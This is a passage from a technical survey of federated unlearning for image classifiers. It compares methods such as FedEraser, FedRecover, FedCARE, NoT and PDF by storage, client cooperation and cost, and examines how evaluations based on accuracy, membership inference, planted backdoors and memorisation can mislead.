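which has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one.
4. It averages the calibrated updates by the clients' amounts of data and adds the result to the rebuilt model.

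If a client's old update was $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and brief training now gives $(0.8,0.6)$, which has length 1, the server uses $(4,3)$. This vector has the new update's direction and the old one's length. Brief training is enough because it only has to supply the direction. Skipping every second round halves the work, and halving the local training halves it again, so Liu and colleagues expect a fourfold speedup, and they measured speedups of 3.4 to 4.8 times.

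When Liu and colleagues replayed the old updates without calibration, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41%, compared with 56% for FedEraser. However, calibration corrects only an update's direction and keeps the old length. In the two-client example, A's second update has length 1.25 only because B had moved the model away from A's optimum. A rerun without B would leave the model at 0, where A's new update is zero and the formula is undefined. If noise made A's new update even slightly nonzero, FedEraser would scale it up to length 1.25.

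FedRecover, by Cao and colleagues, corrects the length as well. The server stores every global model and every client update. It then repeats the training from the start, but estimates most of the clients' updates itself. In round $t$, let $\bar w_t$ be the old global model, $\bar g_t^k$ the gradient that client $k$ sent then, and $\hat w_t$ the rebuilt model. The estimate is

$$\hat g_t^k=\bar g_t^k+\tilde H_t^k(\hat w_t-\bar w_t),$$

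where $\tilde H_t^k$ approximates the curvature of the client's loss. In the example, A's gradient in round 2 was 2.5 at the old model, 2.5. The rebuilt model is at 0 and the curvature is 1, so the estimate is $2.5+1\times(0-2.5)=0$. The model stays at 0, exactly as in a rerun.

The server doesn't have the data to measure curvature directly, so it estimates the curvature by asking clients for exact gradients in some rounds and comparing them with the stored ones. If the model differs by 2.5 and the gradient differs by 2.5, the curvature along that direction is 1. With many parameters, a standard algorithm called L-BFGS makes this estimate from the last few comparisons without writing out the whole curvature matrix.

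Clients compute exact gradients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. A client also computes an exact gradient whenever its estimated update has an unusually large entry. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule covers 222 rounds, which saves clients about 89% of the work. Replaying the stored gradients with no help from clients gave models that were barely better than guessing.

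Cao and colleagues prove that the rebuilt model approaches the retrained one if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the curvature estimates are exact. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. What Cao and colleagues call "FedAvg" is also closer to FedSGD, with one gradient per client per round. Their estimate relies on this, because an update from several local steps isn't a single gradient.

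FedRecover's savings look smaller when compared with retraining that uses many local steps. Cao and colleagues found that retraining with 50 local steps per round used 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times the computation. On phones, where communication is the main constraint, retraining might be the better choice.

Storage is the larger obstacle. For one million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, Cao and colleagues estimate that ResNet-20, a network with roughly 270,000 parameters, would need about 100 TB. A keyboard model with 10 million parameters would need almost 4 PB.

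Later methods use the history more selectively. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes SIFU, which uses clients' past contributions to bound the forgotten client's influence on each global model, then returns to the most recent model for which this bound is low enough. This helps most with clients that joined late. *EASE* (2026), a method for models that handle several kinds of data, needs the requesting client's full update history. It separates the update directions unique to this client from those it shares with others, and treats only the unique ones as safe to erase.

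### Training in reverse

Halimi and colleagues avoid storing updates on the server by asking the departing client to undo its own training. They designed the method for settings where a few organisations, such as hospitals, all take part in every round.

The departing client $u$ first works out the average of the other clients' latest models. With $N$ equally weighted clients, global model $w^T$ and its own last model $w_u$, this is

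$$w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{N w^T-w_u}{N-1}.$$

Starting from $w_{\text{ref}}$, the client trains to raise its own loss instead of lowering it. A classifier's loss has no upper limit, so without a constraint this would soon produce a useless model. The client therefore keeps its model within a distance $\delta$ of $w_{\text{ref}}$, moving it back to the edge of that region whenever a step goes further. It then sends the resulting model to the server, and the remaining clients run a few ordinary rounds of FedAvg starting from that model.

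In the two-client example, the model is at 3.75 after round 2 and B's last model was 6.25, so $w_{\text{ref}}$ is $(2\times3.75-6.25)/1=1.25$. One reversed step at a learning rate of 0.5 would take B to −3.125. But B must stay within a distance $\delta$ of $w_{\text{ref}}$, so with $\delta=1$ it stops at 0.25. A's further training then brings the model towards 0. The result depends heavily on $\delta$, and the problem doesn't determine its right value. Halimi and colleagues set it to a third of the average distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and ten random models.

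B also influenced the reference model, because it equals A's last model, and A began its last round from a model B had already affected. The method relies on reversed training and the final rounds to remove what remains of that influence.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FedCARE* that those final rounds can also undo the unlearning, because ordinary FedAvg among the remaining clients may move the model back towards its old state. Their method addresses this and the damage that reversed training does to knowledge that other clients share.

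Before any client asks to leave, the server trains a small generator that makes artificial examples of each class, using only the global model. The departing client then computes two gradients, one on its own data ($g_{\text{tar}}$) and one on artificial examples ($g_{\text{ref}}$). It moves in the direction

$$d=g_{\text{tar}}-\frac{\max(0,\langle g_{\text{tar}},g_{\text{ref}}\rangle)}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}},$$

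which removes the part of the step that would raise the loss on the artificial examples. If $g_{\text{tar}}=(3,1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$, the client moves along $(3,0)$.

During recovery, the remaining clients change only the last part of the network, which turns features into class predictions. The server also removes from each average any movement of that part towards its old values. The model can then adjust how it uses its features but can't easily rebuild the ones it lost.

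### Resetting or flipping parameters

Another approach is to damage the parameters that hold the unwanted information and let the remaining clients repair the model. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, choose those parameters by how well an attacker could tell from each one whether the target data was used in training.

In a method by Balordi and colleagues, each client computes the curvature of its loss along every parameter at the final model and sends those numbers to the server. The method approximates the loss near that model as a bowl, in which a small change to the data moves a parameter further where the bowl is flatter. If each parameter is treated separately, its information about the data to be removed grows with the square of the share of its curvature that comes from those data. A parameter with 80% of its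 curvature from the client being removed is then 64 times as revealing as one with 10%. The server resets the most revealing parameters, and brief retraining on the remaining data restores the model's accuracy. The theory assumes that the same data always produce the same model, and Balordi and colleagues leave random training to future work.

In *NoT* (2025), the server multiplies all the parameters in chosen layers by −1, without searching for revealing ones, and the remaining clients then fine-tune the model. The departing client only has to request removal and can delete its data immediately. The sign change doesn't target that client's influence, so fine-tuning has to rebuild whatever the other clients' data support. According to *FedCARE*, this badly disrupts what the model has learned and makes recovery slow.

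SURE, Chen and colleagues' method for split models, falls between the two. It picks the layer that matters most to the forgotten data and scales each parameter in that layer. A parameter that matters greatly to the forgotten data and not at all to the remaining data is multiplied by −1, as in NoT, while one that matters greatly to both can keep its value.

### Preparing for removal during training

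Removing a client can take less work if the training is designed for it. According to *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), FedCIO divides clients into clusters, trains a model in each and combines the models only once, at the end. When a client leaves, only its cluster has to retrain, and the result is exact. With 100 clients in ten equal clusters, removing one means retraining with nine clients instead of 99. But each model learns from less data, and if the server combines the models by averaging their parameters, the result has the weaknesses of one-shot averaging. *One-Shot Federated Model Editing for Device Dynamics at the Edge* (2026) describes another exact method, FATS, as a stabilised form of FedAvg that resamples and quickly retrains.

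Nguyen and Pham's method, PDF, keeps a short record of each client during training. It consists of the average direction of the client's updates to the network's last layer and two numbers, one of which tracks how well those updates agreed with the global model's. Rounds in which the model is learning especially fast count more. When a client leaves, the server ranks the others by

$$\beta\times(\text{agreement with the global model})+(1-\beta)\times(1-\text{similarity to the departed client}),$$

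and runs 20 rounds with only the 25 highest-ranked clients. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the record takes about 20 KB per client, whereas storing every upload would take over 100 GB. However, a rerun would include clients that resemble the departed one, so avoiding them could make the model forget more than the reference does.

Nguyen and Pham report that PDF reduces total communication by about 69% compared with retraining. On CIFAR-10, the original training used 215 GB and retraining used 845 GB. That ratio matches 16 to 63, so retraining apparently used all 63 remaining clients in every round, while the original training sampled 16. If retraining had also sampled 16, it would have needed about 215 GB. PDF's additional rounds used 45 GB, about a fifth of that.

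Differential privacy is another way to prepare for removing a client. If a strict guarantee hides whether a client took part, there is little left to unlearn, but the noise must be added from the first round of training.

### What each method needs

| Method | Kept from training | Who must help afterwards | Training with only some clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | Remaining clients, for a full run | Works, but loses what absent clients taught |
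| FedEraser | All clients' updates at intervals | Remaining clients, in every stored round | Needs the same clients to return |
| FedRecover | Every global model and update | Remaining clients, in about a tenth of rounds | Possible according to Cao and colleagues, who tested only full participation |
| Halimi and colleagues | The departing client's last model | Departing client, then the others briefly | No, unless the client took part in the last round |
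| FedCARE | Global model, used to train a generator | Departing client, then the others briefly | Any remaining clients can do the recovery |
| Balordi and colleagues | Nothing | Departing client and the others | Outside the theory |
| NoT | Nothing | Remaining clients, for fine-tuning | Works, since fine-tuning is ordinary training |
| PDF | One last-layer direction and two numbers per client | 25 chosen clients, for 20 rounds | Yes, if the chosen clients are available |

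FedRecover is hard to use with phones, even if the server has enough storage. To estimate a client's curvature, the server needs both an old and a new gradient from that client for each of several rounds. A phone that trains only once in the whole run can't provide them.

Unlearning methods also differ in whether they need the departing client's help. A hospital that leaves a project has reason to cooperate, but a client that poisoned the model doesn't. Halimi and colleagues' method would also let a poisoner choose the model from which everyone else continues training, as a model replacement attack does. Romandini and colleagues warn that a malicious client could request unlearning to insert a backdoor.

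FedEraser and FedRecover don't need the poisoner's help, but they do need the server to store each client's updates, which secure aggregation prevents it from seeing. PDF has the same problem because it needs each client's last-layer update. If a keyboard company uses secure aggregation and learns some other way which phones were malicious, NoT is the only method in the table that it could use instead of retraining from scratch. Retraining a single cluster would also work if the company had divided its phones into clusters before training.

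## Do comparisons with retraining show that a model has forgotten?

Researchers usually test an unlearning method by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the departed client. The standard tests are accuracy on forgotten and retained data, the success of a planted backdoor, and membership inference, which guesses whether an example was in the training data. A model can match the retrained one on any of these tests and still hold information about the client.

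### Typical experiments

The experiments are small. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, train with FedAvg on ten clients that hold standard image sets, and then remove one client. Other recent studies also remove a single client in their main tests:

| Study | Clients | Image sets | Largest network | Split of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
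| Wei and colleagues | 10 | EMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | IID; Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ |
| Li and colleagues (FedCARE) | 10 | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ |
| Balordi and colleagues | 5 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | IID; Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.8$; one exclusive class per client |
| Chen and colleagues (SURE) | 10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | IID; no shared classes |
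| Nguyen and Pham (PDF) | 64, with 16 per round | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ and 1 |

With five or ten clients, the departed client held roughly a fifth or a tenth of the data, a far larger share than one phone among millions would hold. Nguyen and Pham's study comes closest to the phone setting because only some clients train in each round. It also counts the resources used in both the original training and unlearning, because some methods do extra work during training to prepare for removals.

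### Accuracy on forgotten data

Accuracy on retained data, or on a common test set, measures how much unlearning damaged the model. Accuracy on the departed client's data is harder to interpret, because a model can classify an image correctly without having trained on it. In one of Balordi and colleagues' tests, on Fashion-MNIST with $\alpha=0.8$, the original model got all of the departed client's images right, and a model retrained without that client still got 89.8% right. An unlearned model should therefore score about 90% on those images, and theirs scored 90.4%.

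The right target, the retrained model's score, varies between experiments. When each client had a class that no other client held, Balordi and colleagues' retrained model scored 0% on the departed client's class. Nguyen and Pham gave the departing client wrong labels, and on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.1$ the retrained model scored 6.9% on that client's data. They rank methods by how low their accuracy is on this data, so a version of PDF ranks first with 0%, although several other methods score closer to the retrained model.

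Retrained models also differ from one another, because each run makes different random choices. Balordi and colleagues ran each test 20 times. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.8$, the retrained models classified 62.8% of the departed client's images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Two independent runs would therefore typically differ by about $\sqrt2\times5.1\approx7$ points. The unlearned models averaged 66.7%, which is 3.9 points above the retrained ones, so this score alone couldn't reliably distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one.

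On the common test set, however, the unlearned models scored 51.2% and the retrained ones 70.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for the retrained models. The retrained models scored about 8 points lower on the departed client's images than on the test set, while the unlearned models scored about 15 points higher. The unlearned models probably still retained information about the client's data, and a general loss of accuracy happened to bring their score on that data close to the retrained models' score.

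Combining several scores into one can hide such problems. Chen and colleagues average a model's distance from retraining on four measures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and test data, and membership inference. In one MNIST test, the reference model got none of the departed client's digits right. One unlearning method left a model that still got 95% of them right, and its average gap was 27 points. Another left a model that got only 15% of the retained data right, and its average gap was 34 points. These similar averages don't show that the first method removed almost nothing, while the second erased almost everything the model had learned.

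The reference model may not have forgotten either. Chen and colleagues split each model so that the server computes the later layers, and some of their tests allow a method to change only the clients' layers. The reference model for these tests has retrained client layers but keeps the server's layers, which had already learned from the departed client. On MNIST, it still classified 97% of that client's digits correctly, and one method came within 0.21 points of it on the combined measure. Chen and colleagues treat full retraining as the ideal reference and use partial retraining to isolate the effect of changing only the clients' layers.

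### Membership inference

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because models tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on. Papers report either the share of correct guesses or the AUC, which is the probability that the attack rates a random training example as more likely to be training data than a random outside example. Guessing by coin toss would score 50% on either measure.

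A good test also includes an attack on the original model, to show that the attack works. Balordi and colleagues did this with IID clients on CIFAR-10. The attack was right 64.4% of the time on the original model, 49.8% on the retrained one and 55.0% on the unlearned one. Their method removed about 65% of the attacker's advantage.

But 50% isn't always the right target. In Nguyen and Pham's CIFAR-100 test with $\alpha=1$, the attack's AUC was 62.2% on the retrained model, which had never trained on the departed client's data. The attack presumably detected some other difference between that client's examples and the outside ones, such as the wrong labels. The unlearned models scored between 49.7% and 54.9%, so the ones closest to 50% were furthest from the retrained model's score.

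A score near 50% can also come from a useless model. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.1$, FedEraser scored 49.9% in Nguyen and Pham's test, but its model classified only 9.7% of the retained data correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Li and colleagues tested FedEraser with the same dataset and $\alpha$, and their version reached 81.0% retained accuracy. They used ten clients, while Nguyen and Pham sampled 16 of 64 per round, which probably hurt FedEraser because it needs the same clients to return. The two studies also define retained accuracy slightly differently, but a method that does well in one paper can be a very weak baseline in another.

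An average over a whole dataset can also hide a few badly exposed examples. Suppose the departed client had 1,000 examples, and the attacker can identify 50 of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 950. The AUC is then $0.05\times1+0.95\times0.5=0.525$. Most papers would report that as a good result, even though the attacker is sure about 50 examples.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor gives a cleaner test. The departing client adds a small pattern to its training images and changes their labels to one chosen class. The remaining clients have no such images, so a retrained model doesn't learn to link the pattern to that class. If an unlearned model still assigns images with the pattern to that class, it has kept something it could only have learned from the departed client's data.

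Li and colleagues report all these measures for CIFAR-10. The backdoor figures come from separate runs, and the times cover unlearning and recovery but not preparation, such as training FedCARE's generator.

| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the departed client's classes | Membership inference | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.4% | 78.6% | 50.3% | 0% | 7,892 s |
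| FedCARE | 80.0% | 78.5% | 50.4% | 0% | 125 s |
| FedOSD | 79.6% | 73.3% | 54.1% | 0% | 487 s |
| NoT | 79.3% | 77.5% | 57.4% | 38.6% | 4,078 s |
| FedEraser | 77.6% | 75.2% | 57.3% | 12.6% | 1,466 s |

NoT is within about one point of retraining on both accuracy measures, yet the backdoor still worked on 39% of the images that carried its trigger pattern. Accuracy on the departed client's classes couldn't have revealed this, because it is measured over whole classes rather than on that client's own images.

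A model can have a low backdoor success rate without having recovered. In Balordi and colleagues' MNIST test, the backdoor made the model misread digits marked with a pattern as nines. Unlearning cut its success rate from 100% to 10%, which they describe as close to random guessing. But a retrained model misread marked digits as nines only 0.1% of the time, so guessing isn't the right reference. The pattern still caused errors in the unlearned model, which read only 57% of marked digits correctly, compared with 99% for the retrained one.

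### Forgotten knowledge can come back

FedCARE restricts the recovery rounds that follow unlearning to keep the model from moving back towards its old state. When Li and colleagues used ordinary FedAvg for recovery instead, the backdoor worked on 45.8% of marked images in the final model, compared with 0% for the full method. When they froze the clients' feature layers but left out the server's additional filter, the rate was 20.7%.

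The remaining clients had only clean images, so they can't have taught the model the backdoor again. More likely, the unlearning step suppressed the backdoor without fully removing it, and ordinary training brought it back. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because it comes from comparing final models instead of following one model through recovery.

In another test by Li and colleagues, all clients deleted their images of one CIFAR-10 class. A retrained model got 0% of that class right. NoT, which flips the signs of some layers and then fine-tunes, still got 54.1% right with non-IID clients and 33.9% with IID clients. No client had images of the class during fine-tuning, so this knowledge must have come from the original model, probably through the layers that NoT leaves unchanged.

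Accuracy on the departed client's ordinary images may also rise during recovery, but this alone doesn't mean unlearning failed. Wei and colleagues point out that the model can learn whatever the remaining clients' data have in common with the departed client's, as it would during retraining. The return of a deleted class or a planted backdoor is better evidence of relearning, because the model couldn't have learned either from the remaining data.

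### Measuring what the model memorised

Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove only what the departed client's data alone could teach. Removing shared knowledge as well would make the model worse, and would do most harm to the remaining clients whose data resemble the departed client's. The usual measures don't separate the two, so Wei and colleagues give each of the departed client's examples a memorisation score:

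$$\text{mem}(x,y)=\Pr[\text{original model classifies } x \text{ as } y]-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Pr[\text{retrained model } j \text{ classifies } x \text{ as } y].$$

If the original model always gets an image right and the retrained models get it right one time in five, the score is 0.8. Wei and colleagues sort the examples by score, divide them into groups and compare the unlearned model with retrained ones in each group. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with non-IID clients, in percent. Their own method, FedMemPrune, resets the parameters that change least during the remaining clients' training and then fine-tunes the model.

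| Departed client's examples | Retrained | FedMemPrune | NoT | FedOSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 21.7 | 27.3 | 47.0 | 56.1 |
| Next 5% | 22.9 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Next 5% | 26.1 | 29.7 | 45.9 | 42.5 |
| Next 5% | 29.1 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 38.3 |
| Other 80% | 65.3 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| All | 61.3 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 61.5 |

Across all the examples, FedOSD is the closest to retraining, only 0.2 points away. But it is 34 points too high on the most memorised 5% and 3 points too low on the other 80%, and these errors partly cancel in the total. Li and colleagues found that FedOSD removed a backdoor completely, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it can still leave many unusual examples in the model.

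The retraining target is least certain for the most memorised group, where retrained models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, compared with 0.3 for all examples. FedOSD's gap from that target is still more than three times the 9.3-point standard deviation.

Sorting the examples by score may also make the target too low, because an example can land in the top group when the retrained models got it wrong by chance. If each retrained model has an even chance of getting an image right, three of them will all get it wrong one time in eight, and the image will look fully memorised. A fair test needs additional retrained models that weren't used in the sorting. The sorting can't explain the whole gap, because FedMemPrune's models also scored only 27.3% on that group. But FedMemPrune isn't always the closest method to retraining. With IID clients on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters,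 NoT was 1.1 points from retraining on the most memorised 5%, compared with 5.7 for FedMemPrune. On the next 5%, NoT was 23 points below retraining and FedMemPrune was 4 points below.

The usual measures are still defensible. Computing memorisation scores reliably requires several retrained models, while the usual comparison needs only one. For the other 80% of examples, every method in the table is within 3 points of retraining. Researchers can also choose a measure that suits their data. Balordi and colleagues use accuracy when clients' data differ, and membership inference when clients are IID, because accuracy then barely separates the original model from a retrained one. Reporting several measures together also catches more failures. In Li and colleagues' tests, NoT's accuracy looked fine, but its membership inference and backdoor scores did not. These points support using the measures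 to reject bad methods. They give weaker support for certifying good ones, because the examples that a model memorises are often the unusual ones, whose owners may have the most to lose.

### Retraining on the same budget

Unlearning is worthwhile only if it takes less work than retraining to a similar quality. Khan and colleagues tested this for FedRecover, which rebuilds a model from stored updates and collects exact updates from clients in only some rounds. With exact updates in about 20% of rounds, FedRecover reached roughly 76% accuracy. They then retrained from scratch with the same number of exact updates, using the honest clients for 40 rounds, and reached roughly 80%. The dataset was probably FEMNIST, the only one they trained on for 200 rounds.

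The two accuracies are approximate, so the size of the four-point gap matters less than FedRecover not being more accurate than retraining. Retraining is better even when the accuracies are equal, because it needs no stored updates and leaves nothing of the removed clients behind. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store the clients' updates for an MNIST run with FedSGD over 1,000 rounds.

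FedRecover's advantage depends on retraining being slow. It needs 222 rounds of exact updates, far fewer than the 2,000 rounds of FedSGD it is compared with, but Khan and colleagues trained an MNIST model to 98% in only 50 rounds of FedAvg. A server could therefore retrain that model from scratch with less than a quarter of the communication that FedRecover needs for the 2,000-round run. Clients do more computation in each FedAvg round, so this advantage applies mainly where communication is the bottleneck.

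Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover worked perfectly with FedAvg on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but retraining with the same number of exact updates did equally well. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, FedRecover's models ended 11 and 19 points below the attack-free accuracy. These tests may have disadvantaged FedRecover, because its designers assumed each client sends a single gradient, but clients here took many local steps.

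Nguyen and Pham's study lacks this kind of comparison. On CIFAR-10, PDF's extra rounds used as much traffic as about 31 rounds of retraining with 16 clients per round. The original training ran for roughly 150 rounds, judging by its traffic. A model retrained for only 31 rounds might well be worse than PDF's, but comparing the two would show whether PDF's stored records and client rankings are worth having. FedCARE has a stronger claim to be faster than retraining, since its unlearning and recovery took 1/63 of the retraining time on CIFAR-10, and a FedAvg run that short would probably produce a poor model.

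Ordinary training can also account for much of an unlearning method's success. Balordi and colleagues compared resetting the parameters that reveal most about the forgotten data with resetting the same number at random. Resetting the chosen parameters worked clearly better when clients held different data. But on CIFAR-10, most of that advantage disappeared when they retrained the reset parameters for one epoch. They concluded that this epoch was a dominant factor in the result, and cautioned that its effect is probably larger on small datasets and models like theirs.
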